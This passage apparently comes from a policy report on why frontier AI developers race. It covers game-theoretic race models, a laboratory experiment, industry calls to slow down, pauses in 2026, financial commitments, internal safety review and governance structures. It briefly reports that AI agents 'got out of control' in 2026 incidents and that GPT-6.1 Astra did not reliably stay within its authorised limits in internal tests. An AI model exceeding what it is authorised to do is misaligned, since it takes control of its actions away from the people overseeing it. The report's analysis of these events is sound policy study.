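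Suppose, as an invented example, that the prize is again worth 100 and that a disaster costs every firm 200, including any that stayed out. If two firms race, the chance of disaster is 40%, so the winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. Each firm has an equal chance of winning, so before the race is decided it expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 200, or −50. If one firm withdraws, the other carries on alone with a 35% chance of disaster, and the firm that withdrew expects −0.35 × 200, or −70. Each firm therefore stays in the race, although both would have been better off at 0 if neither had started.

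The result assumes, as the Harris school sets out, that firms see enormous value in being first and that a catastrophe is possible. It also assumes that the withdrawing firm believes the race will go on without it and that its own care will make little difference to the danger. A firm with a long lead, or one whose departure would slow the others, would reason differently. When there are enough firms of similar strength, each can truthfully say that its leaving would change very little.

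The effect of extra money or computing power also depends on the number of firms. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also lower the risk, because a firm that expects to gain from AGI will spend some of those resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. A regulator that limits developers' resources could therefore make a market with few developers more dangerous. This result comes from a model, though, and nobody has measured the critical number for the firms that exist now.

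### When firms can watch each other and respond

Real developers can see some of what their rivals do and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the level for which safety research has prepared, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

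Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance together. They compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance at the speed of that research, g, and a firm with a lead may wait for its rival.

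The outcome depends on λ, the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters arrive once capability has passed the safe level. In the version where the hazard is constant above that level, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable, and firms that start level cannot keep pacing for good.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
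- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The term 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, the two firms together do better by racing, and threats between them cannot change this. A firm whose rival will race anyway gains (1 − g)α by racing too, because the rival does it the same harm whether or not it races. It does better by slowing down alone only when the hazard exceeds this larger amount.

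These three cases match the versions of the two-firm game, except that here the firms prefer racing to a joint slowdown in the lowest-risk case. The middle range, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, has width (1 − g)β and exists only because a rival's progress hurts a firm.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in the middle range, with α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half of full speed. Two level firms that slow down together each earn 0.40 per unit of their starting rate of profit, after adjusting for delay and the risk of disaster. If they race, each earns about 0.345. A firm with a small lead that slows until its rival catches up, but whose rival then keeps racing, earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced at once. Trying to slow down therefore lowers its earnings by only about 1.5%, while a joint slowdown could raise them by about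 16%. Even so, a firm that is certain its rival will race will also race, because slowing down would reduce its earnings.

Pacing is easier when safety research is faster, the hazard is higher and firms are more patient. At nine-tenths of full speed, the two cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But if safety research is far behind when the question of pacing comes up, the leader will race forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to danger in the meantime. An agreement to slow down is therefore more useful if it is made early.

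Fudenberg and Koh's model makes pacing harder by counting only a firm's lost profits as the cost of disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier if firms cared about the harm to others. The model makes pacing easier by assuming only two firms, both of which know the hazard and how far safety research has progressed. No developer today can measure the hazard or this progress, and two developers who disagree about the hazard may believe they are in different cases. A third firm that thinks the danger is small would also make pacing harder for the other two, as in the game above.

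### Hidden models and slow news

The same paper then drops the assumption that each firm can see what the other has built. Because firms deploy models internally, a rival learns about a new model only after a delay. A firm that secretly goes to full speed can gain a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival notices. If the delay is six months and safety research proceeds at half of full speed, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. The lead remains even if the rival starts racing when it finds out.

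In the middle range of hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than a certain limit. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is low. If the hazard is high enough, a firm would not want to race even in secret, so pacing survives however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, work inside the firm. Regulators therefore have another reason to care about internal deployment, because secrecy about it makes each firm less willing to hold back.

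Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh concluded that it makes restraint possible. The difference comes from what firms can do with the information. In a single race, a team that learns its rival's capability can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. In a long race, it can also see that its rival is still holding back, and keep holding back itself. AI developers release several models a year, so their situation seems closer to the long race. A monthly ranking of who is ahead may still do some of the harm that Armstrong described, while regular evidence that a rival has not secretly sped up would do more to help firms hold back.

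In an earlier, gloomier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop developing but can never start again. In their model, danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when the last firm stops, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at or before a ceiling, the point at which one more step, taken while the firms are level, no longer adds enough profit to justify the risk.

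Rivalry raises the ceiling on how far firms develop a technology. In one example, two firms share a market, and the hazard grows as the technology advances. If each firm always gets half the market, both stop after about 1.0 units of development. If the shares depend moderately on who is ahead, the formula puts the ceiling at about 3.5, even though the technology and its dangers are the same.

When one firm stops advancing its technology, its rival carries on until it learns of the stop, taking the first firm's customers and prolonging the risk of disaster. If the news takes long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and there is a stable outcome in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. Faster news rules this out but creates a milder problem, since each firm would rather stop second and so waits for the other.

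The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that will never stop. When trust is low, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. In the moderate case, faster news about the rival can do harm at first, because a firm that expects to hear quickly will wait for confirmation instead of stopping unconditionally.

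*Racing to Ruin* relies heavily on the assumption that a firm that stops cannot restart. That fits badly with the past year, in which developers paused and then resumed. Being able to restart makes a pause less risky to try, because a firm can resume if its rivals don't pause too, but it also makes a rival's pause less reassuring. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which allows restarts, seems the better guide to pauses of weeks or months. Neither paper measures how strong the competitive pressure is in practice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to, by calibrating a model that separates the contest for position from the harm each firm does to the others.

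### How people behave in a laboratory race

There is much more theory about AI races than evidence of how people behave in them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

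The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe development, and people's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

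The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but in the full analyses the effect of race position was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). All of these patterns came from exploratory analysis and should be tested again with new participants.

The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the theorists worry mainly about a disaster that hurts everyone. The players were not running companies either. Still, they imitated each other, as one would expect in the high-risk game above, where each player does best by matching the rival's speed or caution. The imitation also suggests that the first few moves in a race matter, since they set what each side expects of the other.

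### Calls to slow down

Some leaders of frontier developers have said they would like to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange.

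On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,386 by September. They included Amodei and, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, but signing did not commit them to do so.

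In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. He went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower growth in capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed evaluators working inside the firms, then coordination across the industry and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other firms, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

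Firms may support rules for the whole industry because, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests, such rules relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Critics argue instead that government intervention would mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. Firms could make the same speeches for either reason, so the speeches don't prove that developers dislike the race. The details of the rules that a firm lobbies for would be better evidence. A firm that wants relief from the race should favor limits that bind rivals of its own size, while a firm that wants protection should favor requirements that are expensive mainly for newcomers.

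It is also unclear from the statements which game the firms think they are playing. In both versions of the game above, two firms would prefer a joint slowdown, by 47.5 to 37.5 or by 47.5 to 20. In the low-risk version, each firm would break the agreement unless someone enforced it, while in the high-risk version each would need only good evidence that the other was keeping to it. Amodei's doubts in January were about enforcement, which suits the low-risk version. The promise of embedded evaluators fits the high-risk version better, because an evaluator can report what a firm is doing but cannot stop it.

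### Anthropic's pledge and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

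The change made an unconditional promise conditional, and the models show why a firm might want that. In both versions of the two-firm game, a firm that is careful whatever its rival does fares badly against a fast one. However, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slowly can benefit a firm, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. Anthropic's decision to give up its unconditional commitment suggests that its managers no longer expected that response, or doubted that rivals had ever believed the promise. But the company may simply have come to find the pledge burdensome, and the change in the document does not show that Anthropic then built or released anything it would otherwise have held back.

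Later in the year several developers slowed down without any agreement. The models predict this less easily:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), said that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
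- In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, and said that it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.
- On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

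In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no firm would pause. These firms did, but after incidents in which their own AI agents had got out of control, so the danger was visible and a particular company was answerable for it. The pauses were also short: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the report that it had shelved the previous version. A firm near the front may lose very little by pausing for two weeks, and Fudenberg and Koh's example suggests that a brief slowdown can have almost no downside. The pauses show that firms can hold back despite rivalry, but not that one would do so for a year while a competitor pulled ahead, which is the case that worries the theorists.

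### Reputation and liability

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagrees with Amodei. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, he implied in September that the industry had no need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The argument for this position is that firms have their own good reasons to be careful, because customers leave a supplier whose product fails and people who suffer harm can sue. If those costs are high enough, each firm will look after safety out of self-interest and the race will do little damage.

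The two-firm game gives a rough idea of how high is "high enough". Suppose a disaster costs each firm the prize plus a further loss from damages and lost customers. In the low-risk version, going fast is worth an extra 20.5 and raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, whatever the rival does. A firm would therefore choose to be careful only if the further loss exceeded 205, more than twice the value of the prize. *The Suicide Region* (2025), a more elaborate model of the race to AGI, similarly finds that the race stops only if firms bear the cost of ruin themselves, and that waiting becomes worthwhile again once private liability passes a threshold.

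Firms may give such losses less weight than they have in the calculation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that for many developers the most salient threat to survival is falling behind competitors, because disasters that would bring huge claims are rare and uncertain. It cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, its only team working solely on controlling future superhuman systems, as a sign of this pressure. The decision is weak evidence by itself, since the work may have continued elsewhere. A stronger argument is the legal one that a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough, harming more people does not cost the firm more.

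Reputation and liability should therefore work best against failures that are fairly common, that outsiders can trace to one company, and that the company will survive. The incidents behind the pauses of 2026 were of that kind. After a catastrophe that ended the industry, a firm would have no customers left to lose and there might be no courts to hear lawsuits, so reputation and liability give it little extra reason to avoid one.

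## What pushes in the same direction inside the firm

Even without a close rival, a developer would have reasons to hurry. Developers have promised large sums to suppliers and taken money from investors who expect fast growth. The people who want a launch usually outrank the people who test the model, and both groups need the same chips. Shortcuts can also become routine when they do no visible harm.

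### Money already committed

A large data centre takes a year or two to build, so a developer has to order computing capacity before it knows what its next models will earn. The contracts fix its payments for years, and investors value the firm on the assumption that revenue will catch up. Managers can do little to reduce the payments, but they can try to raise revenue, most obviously by releasing a better model.

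In July 2026, OpenAI prepared a presentation for a computing deal, and the *Financial Times* later reported some of its contents. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, the company expected to spend about $856bn on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, an average of about $14bn a month. The total is nearly 24 times the roughly $36bn in revenue it expected for 2026. In February, OpenAI had told investors that the figure was around $600bn. Stan cautions that the February figure covered compute while the July one added infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition.

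OpenAI plans to pay for its compute by increasing revenue. The presentation put revenue at $350bn in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year for four years. At 50% a year, which is still very fast, revenue would reach only about $182bn. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports a more recent estimate from The Information that revenue will triple to $105bn in 2027. If it then rose steadily to $350bn, OpenAI's revenue would total about $880bn over the five years, barely more than the compute bill, leaving little for salaries. OpenAI nonetheless expected to use up only $278bn of cash over the period, less than the $305bn it had projected in May, because partners are financing much of the construction. Those partners now also need OpenAI's revenue to grow.

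Anthropic's commitments are of a similar size. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417bn in future compute and infrastructure leases from this filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put total compute commitments at roughly $800bn, presumably because Mowshowitz also counted contracts other than leases.

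The two firms differ more in how they are paying for this. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the third-quarter operating losses below. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the revenue, with a warning that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. The figures for money on hand come from Mowshowitz for Anthropic and from NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* for OpenAI.

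| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | about $17bn |
| Growth on the second quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $10.9bn | $567m |
| Money on hand | over $130bn | $131bn |

The more immediate pressure on both companies comes from what investors will pay in the next funding round, rather than from the risk of running out of money. OpenAI expects to spend $45bn of cash this year, so if its $130bn is all cash, it could continue at that rate for almost three years. A month of extra testing would not bankrupt either firm.

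OpenAI came under that pressure in December. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50bn, about 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Shares in SoftBank, a major backer, fell by as much as 10% in a day. By then OpenAI was trying to raise $20bn at a valuation of $1.25tn, after earlier hoping for at least $30bn at $1.4tn. The company replied that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and its advertising was growing rapidly.

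The *Journal* attributed much of the shortfall to a slow start for GPT-6.2. That can't be the whole explanation, because growth had stalled at the end of September and OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.2 Astra until 17 November. Price cuts may have contributed, as may OpenAI's decision to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, though none of these reports links that decision to the shortfall. If managers at other firms do link them, they will conclude that holding back a flagship model is expensive.

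The large technology companies that own data centres have made commitments too. In February 2026, *The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) listed planned capital spending for the year of $200bn at Amazon, $175–185bn at Alphabet and $115–135bn at Meta. Amazon's chief executive raised Amazon's figure to $220bn in July, *Fortune* reported. Companies spread the cost of the chips over six years in their accounts, but Buntz expects a top-tier cluster bought in 2026 to be a commodity by 2027. A company therefore wants its newest chips to start earning money immediately.

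Buntz also explains why an individual executive would rather spend too much than too little. An executive who overspends along with everyone else can say that the whole industry made the same mistake. One who wrongly holds back loses capacity, staff and customers, and has no such excuse. Buntz is reasoning from incentives and has no data on how executives actually decide. Overspending may not remain the safer choice, because investors have started to punish it. Fears of excess capacity contributed to the fall in technology shares in November.

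### Who can stop a launch

Every frontier developer employs people to test its models for danger. Their influence depends on whether a launch can go ahead when they object or haven't finished testing. Suppose a firm has announced a launch for 1 June, and on 25 May its testers find that the model sometimes helps with hacking when it should refuse. If the testers must sign off, the firm cannot launch until they are satisfied. If they only advise, the launch goes ahead unless they persuade an executive who is also responsible for the quarter's revenue. That executive has to weigh an uncertain danger against a delay whose cost the sales department can calculate.

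OpenAI's rules have been closer to the advisory kind. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release, so the executives do not have sole control over releases. But the committee's members are outside directors, who depend on the firm's managers and staff for most of what they know about a model.

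Former and current employees have described this pressure. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers now had days instead of months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, but testers would still have little time to investigate a surprising result.

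A firm can also bypass its reviewers. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board to approve major releases, but in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The *New York Times* reported in June 2024 that Microsoft first disputed this account and then confirmed it.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls the general pattern ethics suppression, which occurs when a firm's formal ethical oversight has little practical effect on its decisions. He distinguishes it from ethics washing, in which a firm adopts ethical language mainly for its image. Under ethics suppression, the commitment may be sincere and the review process real, but the reviewers have visibility but no authority. He suggests that this can happen when reviewers lack the power to escalate concerns, when shorter development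 cycles leave them no time, or when responsibility is scattered over so many departments that nobody can settle a dispute.

Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. He coded these by hand along five dimensions: formal ethics structures, their authority over decisions, competitive pressure, the capacity to escalate concerns, and the outcome. All four firms had visible ethics structures, but he concluded that these had less influence than their visibility suggested. He stressed fragmented responsibility at Google, and the departures of safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis at OpenAI. He found that oversight at Meta was mostly a reaction to problems after deployment.

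Frimpong's study design can't show that competition caused any of this. He chose only firms that faced strong competition and already had documented controversies or disputes over ethics, so he had no firms with less competition or without such disputes for comparison. Some of his evidence also predates the race he blames. Google's ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left in December 2020 and February 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. (Frimpong writes that Google dismissed both, while Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.) He acknowledges that conflict is less visible at Microsoft but still counts the company as an example of the risk. The Bing trial in India would have been much stronger evidence.

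He also acknowledges that he worked alone, conducted no interviews and saw no internal records, and he presents the result as a framework for further research. The study is most useful for its distinction between visibility and authority, which an official can check. A firm whose safety staff have real authority should be able to name a launch those staff delayed and say who tried to overrule them. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is a promising candidate. An official would want to know whether the testers could have forced that decision or had to persuade an executive.

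### One pool of chips

Safety staff need computers to run tests on, as well as the authority to run them. Developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers, train new models and study whether those models are safe.

Suppose a firm has 100,000 chips, of which customers use 60,000, research 35,000 and safety work 5,000. If customer demand rises by 10%, the firm needs another 6,000 chips, and new ones will take months to arrive. The firm has contracts with its customers, and its research chips are in use for a training run that the next product depends on. Safety work has no customer waiting for it and, in most weeks, no deadline. Taking all the safety team's chips would still leave the firm 1,000 short. Even if every group gives up chips in proportion to its size, somebody has to defend the safety team's share each time demand rises.

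In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had run out of graphics chips and would have to release GPT-4.5 in stages.

The best-documented dispute over how much computing power safety research gets also comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team. *Fortune* reported that month, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

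The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023, so if the company's total had since grown fourfold, the same chips would be only 5% of it. There is also no agreed way to count safety compute, so a firm that trains its model to follow instructions better can call the work either safety or product development.

A shortage of computing power is likely to delay the research a firm needs to decide what to test for, but not the routine tests it reports at launch. Asking a finished model several thousand test questions takes very little computing power compared with training it. Studying how a large model works inside, or training one repeatedly to see which methods make it behave as intended, takes far more.

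A shared pool of chips can also make a pause cheaper. When OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, it could in principle have used the idle chips to serve customers. That would not have worked in September, when OpenAI also said it was pausing its most capable models' use of tools.

### Shortcuts that do no visible harm

NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 is the usual example of how an organisation's standards can fall without anyone deciding to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

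The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber rings sealed the joints between them. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found that it had after the second flight, in 1981. They ran tests, calculated that a ring would still seal with more damage than they had seen, and accepted the risk. The damage returned on later flights and was sometimes worse. Each time, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted and found it tolerable. On the evening before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold weather forecast for the morning. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after NASA managers challenged the engineers' data. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died.

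Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had largely followed the agency's own procedures, and that years of careful paperwork had convinced them the risk was acceptable. Pressure to fly on time mattered because it had shaped what everyone regarded as normal. She rejected the common conclusion that the managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

Parts of this account fit AI developers well. When a firm cuts testing from months to weeks and nothing bad happens, the shorter schedule becomes the standard, and a tester who asks for months the next time has to explain why. Employees who were uneasy about the first cut may have left, and new ones have only worked with the shorter schedule.

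The comparison with NASA also fits poorly in other ways. NASA's engineers had a written design and could see when they departed from it. AI developers have no comparable specification for how a safe model behaves, and they revise their tests constantly, so it is often unclear whether a standard has been lowered or only changed. Some of the clearest reductions in standards were also deliberate. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause in a published rewrite of its policy.

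Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is mixed evidence for Vaughan's account. Anthropic adopted stricter protections for the model as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Nobody had been harmed, so Vaughan's account would have predicted slipping standards. But Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that shortly before the release Anthropic had narrowed its security requirement so that it no longer covered some employees who could already reach the systems handling the model's weights. Anthropic made this change just before the requirement took effect, which looks more like a firm adjusting a rule that it would have had trouble meeting than the erosion through repeated harmless exceptions that Vaughan described.

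AI agents had gone a long time without causing visible harm until the incidents of 2026, and the firms responded by pausing. NASA also tightened its rules after *Challenger*, but in 2003 it lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of accepting that foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the craft. The official investigators saw the same pattern as before *Challenger*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new caution may fade in the same way. To detect this, officials could check whether a firm has started to label a recurring test failure as "expected", and who approved the label.

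### Non-profit control, benefit corporations and trusts

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted unusual legal structures, partly to keep investors from pushing them too hard. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, whose board later controlled the company that sold its products. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had gone. The employees were motivated by money as well as loyalty, since they were due to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86bn. The board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff. The episode did not stop or delay any publicly known model.

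The non-profit's legal form did affect a later decision, because officials outside the company could enforce it. OpenAI had planned to remove the company from the non-profit's control, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In October 2025 the business became a public-benefit corporation, with a non-profit foundation holding about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

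A public-benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where both firms are incorporated, only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue over a failure to balance these interests. The law therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but the public cannot use it to make them do so.

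Anthropic has added two further layers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. If they decide by simple majority, four founders can outvote all outside investors combined on those matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five seats for independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which reprints a Reuters report, the board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

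This arrangement protects the founders from investors, but it will slow the firm down only if the founders want to slow down. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both groups own shares, so both would lose money from a long delay. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

There is no public record of the trust blocking or delaying a release. Outsiders could not easily tell if it had influenced decisions in private, or by choosing directors who would have objected to a reckless proposal. Two known decisions suggest it has not mattered much. Anthropic's leaders held back the first version of Claude in 2022, before the trust had any directors on the board, because they feared setting off a race. The company dropped its pledge to pause in 2026, when the trust was fully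 in place.

### Sincere belief and plain carelessness

Money does not easily explain Anthropic's 2022 decision about Claude. Many people who run these companies say that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that the world will be safer if careful people build it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the organisation has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affects society. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. If its leaders believe this, they have a reason to move fast even without pressure from investors.

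Belief and money are hard to separate as motives because they usually favor the same decisions. People who think the race is a mistake tend not to join these firms, or leave them, so the sincerity of those who remain is little evidence that they are right. One consequence of the belief can be checked, though. Someone who wants to be first for the sake of safety should use some of any lead to be more cautious. Anthropic's current policy roughly allows for this, since it keeps the possibility of a pause for when the firm is well ahead. But Mowshowitz reports that in its prospectus Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. A prospectus is a sales document that lawyers have written defensively, so it is poor evidence of what the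 founders think, but better evidence of what they expect to have to deliver.

Carelessness is a simpler explanation than pressure. These firms have grown very quickly, and a company that doubles its staff will make mistakes that nobody had an incentive to make. But if carelessness were the only cause, we would expect some mistakes to waste time, with tests running too long or launches slipping for no reason. Almost all the known mistakes saved time. This is evidence of pressure, but it isn't decisive, because careful work is slow and a careless firm will save time whatever its motives. Journalists are also more likely to hear about a test that a firm skipped than one it repeated unnecessarily.

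Internal records could distinguish these explanations better than public records could. If managers fixed a launch date before the tests began and refused to move it when a problem appeared, the pressure came from the schedule. If they discussed the danger and decided that a rival would be worse, they acted on a belief about the competition. If nobody noticed the problem, the firm needs better procedures, and removing competition would not provide them.

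## Choosing which firms and models to watch

Officials can demand a firm's test results and launch records only if a law covering the firm allows it. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which developers to cover before they know much about any of them. So far they have relied mainly on training compute, and American lawmakers have also used the developer's revenue.

### The laws in force and on the way

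The European Union and three American states have laws aimed at the developers of the largest models. The table also includes a bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act.

| Regime | Whom it covers | From when | Who checks or enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
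| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500m in the previous year | 1 January 2026 | The state Attorney General. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the state Attorney General |
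| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, under a law inspired by California's | Yearly audits begin in 2028 | Independent auditors check compliance |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Not law | The US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in |

Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, gives the starting dates for the three states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, makes the link between Illinois and California and treats the choice of companies as one of the decisions California still has to make. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

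Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

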